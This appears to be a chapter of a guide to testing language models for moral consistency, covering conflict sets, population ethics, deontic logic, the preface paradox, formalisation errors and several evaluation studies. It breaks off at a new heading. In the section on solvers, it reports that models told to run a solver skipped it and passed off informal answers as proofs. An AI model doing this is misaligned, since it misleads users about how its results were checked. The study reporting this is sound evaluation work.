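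Comparing answers two at a time can miss contradictions. The three statements about factory-farmed meat are *pairwise consistent*, meaning that any two of them can be true together, but all three can't be. Checking pairs is quick, since twenty answers form only 190 of them. But a contradiction may appear only in a larger group, and twenty answers form 1,140 groups of three, 4,845 groups of four, and more than a million groups of all sizes.

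A *minimal conflict set* is a set of statements that cannot all be true, although removing any one of them leaves statements that can. The three statements about meat form such a set. A pairwise check finds only conflict sets with two members, such as "the purchase is wrong" and "the purchase is permissible".

### Three worlds and four commitments

Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) compares three possible worlds, using a welfare scale on which 0 is neutral and positive numbers represent lives worth living.

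| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 101 million + 99 million = 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Many people would accept all of the following:

- *Benign addition*: if everyone in a world becomes better off, and new people with lives worth living join them, the result is a better world.
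- *Equality with gains*: if two worlds have the same population, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better. (Huemer's name for this is "non-anti-egalitarianism".)
- *Transitivity*: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
- *Denial*: Z is not better than A.

"Better" means better as far as welfare goes, and the worlds are alike in justice, freedom, knowledge and so on. A+ is better than A by benign addition, because the original million each gain a point and the 99 million newcomers have lives just worth living. Z is better than A+ by equality with gains, because the population is the same, the total rises from 200 to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and everyone is equal. Z is then better than A by transitivity, which contradicts the denial that Z is better than A.

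The philosopher Derek Parfit, who first proved a result of this kind, gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any world full of happy people, a large enough world of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Huemer accepts this conclusion, though he says most philosophers still reject it.

Any three of the four commitments can stand together. For each three, there is a way of ranking worlds that satisfies them:

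- Ranking worlds by total welfare satisfies everything except the denial.
- Ranking them by average welfare satisfies everything except benign addition, since A+ has an average of only 2.
- Ranking them by the welfare of the best-off person satisfies everything except equality with gains. Hardly anyone would defend this view, but it is consistent.
- To keep everything except transitivity, call one world better than another only when benign addition or equality with gains requires it. Neither principle compares Z with A directly, because Z has more people and the original million are worse off there. So A+ beats A and Z beats A+, but Z doesn't beat A.

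The four commitments are therefore a minimal conflict set. A tester who checked all six pairs and all four groups of three would find no inconsistency.

Logic doesn't determine which commitment to drop. Opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion most often attack benign addition. But everyone who would exist in either world would prefer A+ out of self-interest, because the original million are better off in it and the others get a life worth having. Some philosophers doubt that the welfare of people who exist in only one of the worlds should count, but A+ is still better on their view, since the original million exist in both. Huemer thinks the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is false is the weakest of the four, partly because people imagine which world they would rather live in, and partly because nobody can really picture the difference between a million lives and a hundred million.

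A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity. Huemer gives two arguments against them. The first is the *money pump*. Suppose somebody prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, and now has P. They will pay a little to swap P for R, a little more to swap R for Q, and more again to swap Q for P, so they end up with P again but have less money. The second argument uses four unrelated options, where P is better than Q, Q is better than R, R is better than S, and S is better than P. Having P and R together should be better than having Q and S together, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having Q and S should also be better than having P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each combination is then better than the other, which is absurd. Both arguments are strong, though each has premises that a determined opponent can reject.

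A tester should therefore ask the model whether "better than" is transitive instead of assuming that it is. The answers that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+ and that Z is not better than A contradict each other only if "better than" is transitive.

The exact wording also matters. In an earlier version of the argument, the original million gain nothing when the new people arrive. Parfit held that A+ might then be neither worse than A, nor better, nor equally good, because the two might not be fully comparable. If a model says only that A+ is "not worse" than A, it does not follow that Z is better than A, even with transitivity. Huemer gave the original million an extra point partly to rule this out. A model could also refuse the comparisons altogether. Peter Geach and Judith Thomson held that nothing is simply better. A thing can only be better as a member of some kind, such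 as a better pen, or better for somebody. A model that took their view would reject both the question and benign addition.

Current models' training data very probably includes discussions of the Repugnant Conclusion, so the models may recognise Huemer's worlds and repeat a learned position on them. To make this less likely, the tester could use new numbers and describe the worlds as three possible futures for an island, without the famous names. New numbers are easy to produce because, as Huemer points out, the argument works however small Z's advantage in total welfare is, provided the tester chooses a suitable A+.

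The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems about ranking populations. Each shows that no ranking can meet all of a few conditions that look undemanding. A tester can use each set of conditions as a conflict set already proved inconsistent. But the conditions are long and abstract, and a model may agree to one without applying it to any particular population, so a tester should also ask about concrete populations.

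### When duties conflict

Moral conflicts seem to give another supply of contradictions. In an example from Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Mary has promised one friend to meet her at the airport at seven, and another friend to meet him at the gym at seven. The two places are far apart. Let O(a) mean "Mary ought to be at the airport at seven" and O(b) mean "Mary ought to be at the gym at seven". Then:

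1. O(a).
2. O(b).
3. Mary cannot do both a and b.
4. If O(a) and O(b), then O(a and b). This is the joining rule, which philosophers call *agglomeration*.
5. If O(a and b), then Mary can do both. This applies the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that Mary ought to do both, but statements 3 and 5 imply that this is false. So the five statements can't all be true, although any four of them can.

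Nobody disputes that Mary can't be in two places at once, but philosophers have rejected each of the other statements. One option is to deny that she ought, all things considered, to keep both promises. Kant, Mill and Ross tried to show that their theories allow no genuine dilemmas. On Ross's view, each promise gives Mary a pro tanto duty, but only one can be her duty overall.

Bernard Williams accepted both oughts but rejected the joining rule. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he argued that a person in Mary's position thinks she ought to do *each* of the two things but doesn't think she ought to do both. "Can" works the same way, since Mary can get to the airport and can get to the gym, but can't get to both. The logicians Bas van Fraassen and Lou Goble have also built systems without the rule.

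Other philosophers, such as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, reject "ought implies can". In one of his examples, which Beirlaen reports, a speaker of ordinary English can say that Jones ought to jump over the moon. If "ought" implied "can", it would follow that Jones can. The example is weak, because the natural reply is that the sentence is false. Cases in which people make themselves unable to do what they promised are more persuasive, since someone who gambles away the rent still seems to owe it.

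Williams's solution blocks some reasonable inferences, as Beirlaen illustrates with a case from John Horty. Smith ought to serve in the army or do alternative service, and, as a pacifist, he ought not to serve in the army. Everyone would conclude that he ought to do alternative service. To derive this, we join the two oughts into one, "Smith ought to do one or the other and not serve in the army", and then draw the consequence. The conclusion doesn't follow without a rule that lets us join them.

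Beirlaen proposes keeping the rule but restricting it to cases where the person can do both things. Smith's conclusion then follows, and so does the conclusion that Mary ought to meet both friends if one appointment is at seven and the other at ten. If both are at seven, she can't meet both friends, so the rule doesn't combine the two oughts and no contradiction arises.

Some restriction is essential if a program does the checking. Standard *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, has the joining rule and also a rule that people ought to do whatever follows logically from what they ought to do. Agamemnon, as a commander, ought to sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy, but as a father he ought not to kill her. The joining rule implies that he ought to both kill her and not kill her. Everything follows from a contradiction, so by the second rule he also ought to burn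 his ships and do anything else. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, discuss this "deontic explosion" and favour a logic that restricts both rules. If a model's answers included one such dilemma, a program using the standard rules would count the model as committed to the claim that every act is obligatory.

### What counts as a contradiction between rules

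The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that a moral code could make Mary's position possible without being defective. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), she defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them, whatever circumstances arise in that world. Her definition follows the usual one for statements, which are consistent if there is some possible world in which they are all true. According to the summary on PhilArchive, dilemmas are real on this definition but don't make a moral code inconsistent. She also thought that guilt can still be appropriate for someone in a dilemma.

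"Keep your promises" passes, since there could be a world in which nobody makes promises that clash. Antigone's duties, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, also pass. She ought to bury her brother and ought to obey Creon, the ruler of her city, and she could have done both if Creon had not forbidden the burial. In Williams's example of rules that fail, a man thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. No change in the world would let him obey both, because foxhunting is a blood sport.

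Marcus's test is easy to pass. "Never lie to a patient" and "never distress a patient" are consistent by her definition because a world is possible where the truth never upsets anyone. In a real hospital, they would conflict every week. The published rules that AI companies write for their models could pass just as easily. So a tester who finds a set of rules consistent in Marcus's sense should also count how many of the test's realistic cases bring the rules into conflict. That count measures how much guidance the rules give, which is separate from whether they contradict each other.

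Suppose a model says that Mary ought to be at the airport, that she ought to be at the gym and that she can't do both. These three answers are consistent on their own, so the tester has to ask the model whether a person who ought to do each of two things always ought to do both, and whether people can always do what they ought to do. If the model accepts both principles without restriction, its five answers can't all be true. If it says that the first principle holds only when the person can do both things, its answers are consistent. A tester who scores the first three answers as a failure has assumed that the model accepts both principles, which is the same mistake as assuming a model's beliefs about farming.

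The position of "not" also affects whether two answers contradict each other. "Mary ought to go to the airport" contradicts "It is not the case that Mary ought to go to the airport", but it contradicts "Mary ought not to go to the airport" only if a further principle excludes dilemmas. English speakers often use "she shouldn't go" for either negation, and a model's answer may be just as ambiguous. The same distinction applies to verdicts of "wrong". It is consistent to judge that missing the airport would be wrong and that missing the gym would be wrong, but not that missing the gym would be both wrong and permissible.

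### Reasonable people with inconsistent beliefs

All this assumes that it is a fault to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives an example in which it doesn't seem to be. An author has checked every statement in a new book and believes each of them. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. That belief is modest and sensible. Yet if every statement in the book is true, the preface is false, so the author knows that these beliefs can't all be true.

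Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent statements. Together with the preface, they form a minimal conflict set with 1,001 members, because dropping any one of them leaves 1,000 that can all be true. If the author is 99% sure of each statement, the chance that the book has no errors is about 1 in 23,000, so the preface is almost certainly right.

A language model is in a similar position if it has answered a thousand moral questions and also says, when asked, that some of its moral answers are probably mistaken. It would be perverse to mark the model down for this and give full marks to one that claimed to be infallible. Testers should exclude such admissions from the answers they check for consistency.

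Makinson tentatively suggested that the example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but not that the whole set is. He admitted the unwelcome implication that the author must change some belief to have a rational set. Nearly fifty years later, however, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), he concluded that people can sometimes rationally keep an inconsistent set of beliefs, and tried to say when.

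He discusses the preface along with the *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but combining these beliefs gives the false belief that every ticket will lose. Kyburg concluded that two reasonable beliefs don't always combine into a reasonable belief in both, and he called the habit of always combining them "conjunctivitis".

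Williams made the same argument about duties, and Lissia and Sprenger make the parallel exact. They imagine Laura, a perfectionist historian whose therapist has told her to put one deliberate mistake into her new book. She has good reason to do it, because the exercise will probably help her and one error will hardly harm a long book. But for any particular claim, she has a better reason to report it correctly. So she ought to report each claim correctly and also ought to get one wrong. If the book has more than one claim, no two of these duties conflict, and she can carry out all but one of them whatever she decides.

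Lissia and Sprenger also show that giving up the joining rule for beliefs does not resolve the preface paradox. Suppose an author writes a book with three claims, C1, C2 and C3, and says in the preface that at least one is false. This is logically the same as "if C3, then if C2, then not C1" when "if" has its usual meaning in logic. The author believes C3 and so infers "if C2, then not C1". The author also believes C2 and so infers that C1 is false, which contradicts the author's belief in C1. The argument uses only the step from "if A then B" and A to B, so it does not need the joining rule. A tester uses the same step to get from a principle and a bridging premise to a verdict.

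Lissia and Sprenger restrict both kinds of step. People may join two beliefs as long as they do not already believe that the combination is false. This blocks the paradox, but it has the odd consequence that an author must either believe or disbelieve every combination of the claims in the book. If we also assume that nobody believes what is less likely than not, someone considering a 1,000-ticket lottery must believe of any 501 tickets that the winner is among them. Lissia and Sprenger find this reasonable when the evidence is purely statistical, though many people would want better odds than 501 to 499 before believing something.

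### Why small conflict sets still matter

In the preface paradox, an author reasonably believes that there is a mistake somewhere in a long book. This doesn't obviously excuse an author who knows that three particular sentences on page 12 cannot all be true. Makinson's own criteria distinguish these cases. In 2012 he proposed that people may tolerate an inconsistency when both the smallest inconsistent group among their beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would take a lot of work or mean giving up a lot. The author could keep checking the book, or cut it until almost nothing was left, but at some point neither is worth doing. Kyburg's lottery paradox is convincing with a million tickets and much less so with a dozen, though Makinson thinks that no precise size marks the boundary.

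Probability can make the boundary less arbitrary. The *improbability* of a statement is 1 minus its probability, so someone who is 90% sure of a claim gives it an improbability of 10%. Makinson explains that the improbability of several statements all being true is never more than the sum of their separate improbabilities. The members of a conflict set can't all be true, so the improbability that they are is 100%, and their separate improbabilities must add up to at least that much. In a small set, the average improbability must therefore be high.

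| Statements in the conflict set | Example | Highest confidence possible in all of them equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a purchase is wrong; it is permissible | 50% |
| 3 | the principle, the claim about farms and the verdict on meat | 67% |
| 4 | the commitments about worlds A, A+ and Z | 75% |
| 5 | Mary's two promises | 80% |
| 1,001 | the book and its preface | 99.9% |

If the description of a case stipulates a fact, such as Mary's inability to do both things, that fact is certain. All the doubt must then be divided among the other four statements about Mary, which lowers the limit for her case to 75%.

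This gives a probabilistic version of the consistency requirement, in which a person's degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability but their beliefs need not be jointly consistent. An author who is 99% sure of each statement and nearly certain of the preface meets this requirement. A model that claims to be 90% sure of each of the four commitments about populations violates it. Since the four cannot all be true, the model's doubts about them must add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 40%, and a general admission that it makes mistakes does not close that gap.

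If a tester counts an answer as a belief only when the model is more than 90% confident in it, any conflict set of ten or fewer beliefs is a definite fault. The model's doubts about answers that cannot all be true should add up to at least 100%, and ten doubts of less than 10% each fall short of that. Larger conflict sets may be harmless. Finding that a model's thousand answers are jointly inconsistent therefore means little unless the tester also reports the sizes of the minimal conflict sets, which a program can search for.

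The same arithmetic affects the violation rate. Suppose a model is 90% sure that causing needless suffering is wrong and 90% sure that factory farming causes it. The laws of probability then require it to be at least 80% sure that buying the meat is wrong. If the tester's cutoff for acceptance is 85%, the model can accept both premises without accepting the conclusion and still be coherent. It would be incoherent, however, if it were more than 20% sure that the purchase is permissible. With longer chains of premises, the minimum confidence required in the conclusion can fall further. This is another reason to count contradictions separately from conclusions that the model merely fails to draw.

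Philosophers have argued about Parfit's paradox since the 1980s, and every known solution gives up something attractive. Someone who doesn't know which commitment to reject can still revise their view by becoming less confident. If they find all four commitments about populations plausible, they can be 75% confident of each, or nearly certain of three and very doubtful about the other. They can't reasonably assert all four flatly and then give advice based on whichever one comes up. A fair test should let a model say that each commitment looks plausible and that they can't all be true. Forcing a yes or no to each would turn that answer into a contradiction.

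Asking for degrees of confidence raises two problems. Someone who thinks that moral statements are neither true nor false can't say how likely they are to be true, though even they will want consistent advice. A model's stated percentages may also be as unstable as its verdicts. The tester can instead ask all four questions in each of many conversations and count the answers. If the model says yes to each commitment in 90% of the conversations, it says no to at least one in at most 40% of them, so it accepts all four in at least 60%.

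## Translating moral language into logic

A program that searches for contradictions needs the tested model's answers translated into logical formulas. In recent studies, a second language model often does this. If its formulas are stronger than the original answers, the program reports contradictions that aren't in the answers, and if they are weaker, it misses real ones. The program gives no warning of either error because it only checks what follows from the formulas.

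Logicians call this translation step *formalisation*. Some answers about one dying patient illustrate the common ways it goes wrong.

| Mistake | The model's answers | Careless translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" becomes "should" | A nurse may comfort him with a lie. She may also tell him the truth. | She ought to lie. She may tell the truth. | Invents a contradiction |
| "Always" gets the wrong scope | Someone should always be with him. Anyone may go home to sleep. | One particular person should be with him at every hour. Anyone may go home to sleep. | Invents a contradiction |
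| Two phrases become one symbol | Deceiving him is wrong. Keeping quiet about a grim statistic is fine. | Deceiving him is wrong. Deceiving him about a statistic is fine. | Invents a contradiction |
| One idea becomes two symbols | Deceiving him is wrong. Misleading him about his test results is fine. | D-acts are wrong. This M-act is fine. | Hides a contradiction |
| A background fact is missing | Endangering him is wrong. Doubling his morphine is fine. | E-acts are wrong. Doubling his morphine is fine. | Hides a contradiction |

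### What the mistakes do

Let P(l) mean that the nurse may lie, P(t) that she may tell the truth, and O(l) that she ought to lie. P(l) and P(t) are consistent, even though she can't do both. O(l) and P(t) are inconsistent under the usual rules, because telling the truth would stop her from doing what she ought to do. Translators can easily mistake a permission for an obligation because models seldom write a plain "may". They write that a lie could be considered a justifiable kindness, which might be a permission, a mild recommendation or a report of what some people think.

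The sentence with "always" normally means that for every hour t, there should be some person p at the bedside. The careless version swaps the order, so that there is some person p who should be at the bedside for every hour t. A family that takes turns satisfies the original sentence but not the careless version.

It is debatable whether keeping quiet about a statistic is deception. A translator who uses one symbol for both answers that moral question for the model. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, an early system for checking moral explanations. GPT-3.5 explained why an act was wrong, then translated its explanation into rules. A solver tried to prove from these rules that the act violated a moral norm, such as the norm against physically harming animals. The solver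 was designed to treat different phrases as equivalent if their word-similarity score was high enough.

One of the statements was "I crushed the frog". Two of the rules were that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. The solver matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" with a similarity of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.5, which completed the proof. The verdict about the frog is sensible, but the same step would also classify gently pushing a cow through a gate as physical harm. Word-similarity scores can also be high for opposites, because words like "harmful" and "harmless" appear in similar sentences.

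Splitting one idea into two symbols has the reverse effect. On a normal reading, a model contradicts itself if it condemns deceiving the patient but approves of misleading him about his results. If the translation uses a different symbol for each, the solver misses the contradiction unless another formula connects them. A translation prompt in *Prove What You Can* (2026) tells the translating model to use only the symbols on a given list and not to invent or rename any. This makes splitting less likely, but if the list is too short, translators have to merge ideas that should stay separate.

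The morphine example leaves out the well-known fact that doubling the dose can stop a patient's breathing. Gaps like this are common. Quan and colleagues examined a sample of the explanations that Logic-Explainer had failed to prove, and judged that about 82% were missing a plausible premise. The rest contained no recognisable argument.

Logic-Explainer had GPT-3.5 write any missing premises and try again. After three rounds, 65% of its explanations for an easier set of 166 statements passed the solver's check, compared with 23% of those from ordinary step-by-step prompting. On a harder set of 145 statements, the figures were 55% and 10%. This is an improvement if the aim is to write complete explanations, but in a test of consistency, the same procedure would attribute beliefs to the tested model until a contradiction appeared.

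### A test with 108 replies

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, carried out the whole procedure on moral answers, from asking the questions to counting the conflicts. They wrote four scenarios:

- a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says that he is at the grocery store;
- a library manager has to divide limited funds between busy branches and small ones;
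- a hospital director funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year;
- a manager has to apply a dismissal policy to an employee who is sorry and has had a hard time.

For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the language of duties and rules (deontology), three in that of outcomes (utilitarianism) and three in that of character (virtue ethics). No question named its ethical theory, and each ended "Is this morally correct?" They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and collected 108 replies.

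AI agents built on Google's Gemini, working with human annotators, translated the replies into modal logic. This adds symbols for "necessarily", "possibly", "obligatory" and "permissible" to ordinary logic. The researchers then took the three replies that each model gave for one scenario and school, and compared them two at a time. The paper reports its results as fractions, which correspond to these counts of conflicting pairs:

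| Prompts | GPT-OSS | Llama | Mistral | All pairs | Average printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 25% |
| Utilitarian | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 (19%) | 22% |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 (8%) | 13.75% |

The paper's averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics don't match its own figures for each model and scenario, which give 19% and 8%. The three virtue-ethics conflicts occurred in two of Llama's pairs about the hospital and one of Mistral's about the employee. The abstract emphasises contradiction rates "reaching up to 78%", which is the rate for the deontological prompts about the woman with dementia (seven of nine pairs). Across all three schools, the researchers found conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or 18%.

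The paper prints replies alongside their formulas, so readers can check how it arrived at the 78%. Llama accounts for three of the seven conflicts. It wrote in one reply that whether the lie is morally correct depends on motivations and consequences, in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term consequences, and in the third that it depends on motivations and the mother's needs. The translation turned each "depends on" into "if and only if". From the first two replies, Nokhiz and colleagues derived that considering motivations and consequences is equivalent to an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. They counted this as a conflict because the two ideas are different.

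An equivalence between two different ideas may be false, but it isn't a contradiction, because both ideas can be true. All of Llama's statements about correctness can therefore be true together. The equivalence also doesn't appear in Llama's output. Someone who says that a picnic depends on the weather, and later that it depends on the traffic, has not said that the weather is good exactly when the traffic is light.

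Two more conflicts come from GPT-OSS's replies, and both concern Kant. The first is between a reply saying that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie and another saying that Kantian deontology recognises diminished autonomy, so the duty to preserve dignity can override truth-telling. These accounts of Kant differ, but both formulas begin "if a Kantian ethic applies", so they conflict only if it does apply, which GPT-OSS did not claim. The second conflict also requires the researchers' stated assumption that "strict deontology" in one reply means the same as "Kantian deontology" in another. All three of GPT-OSS's replies favoured the lie. Excluding these five conflicts leaves conflicts in at most two of the nine pairs, or 22%.

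### Different questions, different answers

The researchers describe the three versions of each question as differing only in surface phrasing. In the dementia scenario, one version describes lying as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as putting rigid adherence to a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, then asks the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first version and to telling the truth in the second, so someone with a settled view that the lie is right should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

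The utilitarian prompts about the library contain different facts. In one, the benefit to small rural branches outweighs the added convenience for city dwellers. In another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. Anyone who judges by outcomes should therefore answer them differently.

In the same pair of prompts, the translation turned permission into obligation. Llama called funding the small branches "morally justifiable" and a morally correct decision. The formula for this was "funding the small branches is obligatory". Llama then wrote that funding the busy branches could be considered justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. Two policies can both be justifiable when there is money for only one, so the conflict comes from the word "obligatory", which Llama did not use.

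In the virtue ethics example, Llama wrote that dismissal may be the only morally correct option if a company allows no exceptions to its policies. Elsewhere it wrote that a manager should explore alternatives before deciding. Nokhiz and colleagues get a contradiction by adding, as a background fact, that a manager who dismisses the employee has not explored alternatives. But a manager could explore them, find none and then dismiss the employee. The paper's results table also lists no conflict for Llama in this scenario, although the worked example reports one.

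The method misses a case that looks more serious. When asked about the library in terms of duties, Llama said in one reply that favouring the busy branches is more defensible than a rigid even split. In another, it said that expanding only the busy branches can be seen as systemic discrimination, and it recommended an even split. A library manager who asked both questions would get opposite advice, but the table shows no conflicts for Llama here. The formulas use different symbols for "morally defensible" and "morally justifiable", so a solver could not have connected them.

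Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation may lose nuance when a reply is hedged or ambiguous, and that the framing may introduce unintended cues. Because each prompt received one reply, some differences may also be due to chance. The replies are good evidence that small models' moral advice can follow the framing of a question, but the conflict rates don't reliably measure how often the models contradict themselves.

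### Leaving the rules in English

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examine the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Their system, VeriSpec, keeps the rules in plain language instead of translating them into formulas, and has a language model look for a situation in which following one rule would mean breaking another. They argue that formal languages lose the differences between "may", "must" and "should", along with the document's defaults, exceptions and soft obligations.

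Each rule has a condition P, under which it applies, and a required behaviour Q. It also has an authority level, because the Model Spec ranks its sections and the higher one wins a conflict. Two rules with the same authority are inconsistent if:

- there is a feasible situation s in which both conditions, P₁ and P₂, hold; and
- no behaviour in s satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂, given everything in the document that helps to interpret the two rules.

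This test is stricter than Marcus's definition of consistent rules, because two rules fail the test if they conflict in even one feasible situation.

The researchers extracted 405 rules, which form over 80,000 pairs. To avoid checking every pair, they sorted the rules by topic and authority into 32 groups of 5 to 26. Claude Opus 5 then examined each group five times. Before reporting an inconsistency, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no behaviour could satisfy both rules, and show that no example or exception in the document resolved the conflict. This produced 13 candidates. Two reviewers judged each candidate independently, discussed any disagreements, and confirmed five.

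One confirmed conflict is between a rule that the assistant should operate within applicable law and a rule that it must tell the user when it omits content for legal reasons. A country could require the assistant to leave something out and also forbid it to admit the omission. The assistant could then obey the law only by breaking the disclosure rule. Secrecy laws of this kind are realistic, so the conflict could arise in practice. Adding one sentence to the document about which rule comes first could fix it.

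Another confirmed case fits the definition poorly. A mother describes conduct that puts her child at risk and asks the assistant to say that she is not a bad mother. One rule says that the assistant *may* follow norms of politeness to avoid worsening certain worries about self-image. The other says that it should not flatter users. An assistant that withholds the reassurance satisfies both rules, because the first only permits politeness. The two rules may lead a reader to favor different responses, but they are not inconsistent by Xie and colleagues' definition. Even if the text keeps the word "may", a model or a human reviewer might not treat it as a permission.

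### What 38.5% precision means

VeriSpec's *precision*, the share of its reported inconsistencies that were real, was 5 ÷ 13, or 38.5%. Without the flattery case, it would be 4 ÷ 13, or 31%. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only 13 reports. The first is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

More than half of the 13 inconsistencies in the unreviewed reports were false. Unreviewed counts can also rank models in the wrong order. If a checker reports 13 contradictions for one model, five of them real, and ten for another, six of them real, the first model will look less consistent even though it has fewer real contradictions.

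Precision depended heavily on how the researchers asked for inconsistencies. When they gave Claude Opus 5 the same groups of rules but did not require it to argue for each report in the same way, it made 221 reports, and reviewers confirmed three (1.4%). Two methods that gave it the whole document at once produced 9 and 16 reports, and reviewers confirmed none of them. Often the model reported a tension between two passages but missed an exception nearby.

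Precision also doesn't measure how many inconsistencies a method misses, and nobody knows how many the Model Spec contains. VeriSpec is still a good way to find cases for people to examine, and it costs about $11 per confirmed inconsistency, not counting the reviewers' time. A tester could use the same approach on a model's moral principles, giving the checker the model's stated exceptions and priorities in place of the surrounding document. Without them, the checker would probably report many conflicts that the model could easily explain.

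### Solvers and models as judges

VeriSpec relies on a language model's judgement that no behaviour satisfies both rules. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of judgement with a solver's output in legal reasoning. Five language models were given clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether each clause entailed a further statement, contradicted it or left it open. Each model translated the text into formulas and worked out an answer from them itself. Z3, a widely used solver, computed an answer separately.

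The models' own reasoning was more accurate than the solver's answers in all five cases, by 5 to 21 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 83% on its own and 75% with the solver. Some of the difference comes from bad code. After three repair attempts, 29% of the small Llama model's programs and 24% of DeepSeek's still did not work, though all of Claude's did.

However, when the prompt asked the models to answer by running the solver, they answered without running the code, and often claimed an entailment or a contradiction where the real solver found neither. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (29% when they excluded unusable inputs). A tester who asks a model to "check these answers with formal logic" may therefore get an informal opinion presented as a proof.

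The two methods also tend to make different mistakes. When Claude classified the contract text directly, it wrongly treated an open statement as entailed in 20% of all examples, compared with 4% with the solver. Models tend to fill gaps with plausible assumptions, while a solver uses only the assumptions in its formulas.

Lawyers also fill gaps in what a text says. Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset by strict logic, which changed 71 statements from entailed to open. For example, one clause limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly entail that nobody may use it for purposes not stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether a clause entailed a statement or left it open.

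Translation can also add assumptions before a solver is involved. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request included permissions and continuing obligations that the clause did not mention. A solver would treat these additions the same way as the contract's actual terms.

The solver's caution is preferable in a test of moral consistency because the tester can make up for it by asking more questions. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and then showing those assumptions to a lawyer. In a moral test, the tester could ask the model about them instead. For example, if a contradiction about morphine depends on whether a double dose is dangerous, the tester can ask the model whether it is.

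### Checking the translation

The easiest check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns each formula back into ordinary language and the tester compares the result with the original answer. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) notes that machine translation has long used such comparisons to estimate quality without a reference translation. The paper's procedure traces a failure to a single translation step and repairs only that step.

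The second translator should not have access to the original answer, because it may repeat that answer instead of translating the formula. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the back-translating model receives only the formal rule and an identifier. For the library reply, such a model would have returned "the manager must fund the small branches", and comparing this with the original "morally justifiable" would have exposed the error.

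Back-translation works less well when a symbol stands for a whole sentence. Nokhiz and colleagues use a symbol that means "the situation's moral implications are complex and nuanced", and a translator would return those words unchanged. The translation would look perfect even though the formula captures none of the sentence's logical structure. It helps to keep each symbol's meaning short and to define it before translating.

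Having two translators work independently provides a further check. *SymDiag* (2026) compares two translations of a piece of reasoning to separate real mistakes from translation errors, and flags steps where the translations give the same claim incompatible meanings. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a solver to test whether different formalisations are logically equivalent. If the translators keep disagreeing, the original sentence probably has more than one plausible reading. For example, "Someone should always be with him" could mean that one particular person should stay with him at all times, or only that he should never be alone. The tester should then ask the tested model to specify the intended reading.

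The translators need a shared list of symbols so that a solver can compare their formulas. They should also be different models, or a model and a person, because two copies of one model may well make the same mistake. If both routinely read "justifiable" as "obligatory", their agreement is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

Finally, two reviewers should separately check every reported conflict, and the results should include how often they agreed. Each reviewer needs the original answers, the formulas and a list of all the premises the translator added, and should ask whether somebody could sensibly give both answers. If removing an added premise makes the conflict disappear, the tester has to ask the model about that premise before counting a contradiction.

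Reviewing only the reported conflicts catches false alarms but not missed contradictions. To estimate how many contradictions the method misses, the tester can have people read a random sample of answers in which the method found no conflict, or add known contradictions and count how many it detects. The opposite recommendations about library funding would make a good test case.

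## Finding contradictions with a constraint solver

Once a tester has reliable formulas, a program can search them for contradictions. A *constraint solver* decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Given the formulas for a few hundred answers, it either finds a way for all of them to be true or proves that there is none. The tester can then run it again to find which answers contradict each other and which changes would remove the contradiction.

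### From answers to constraints

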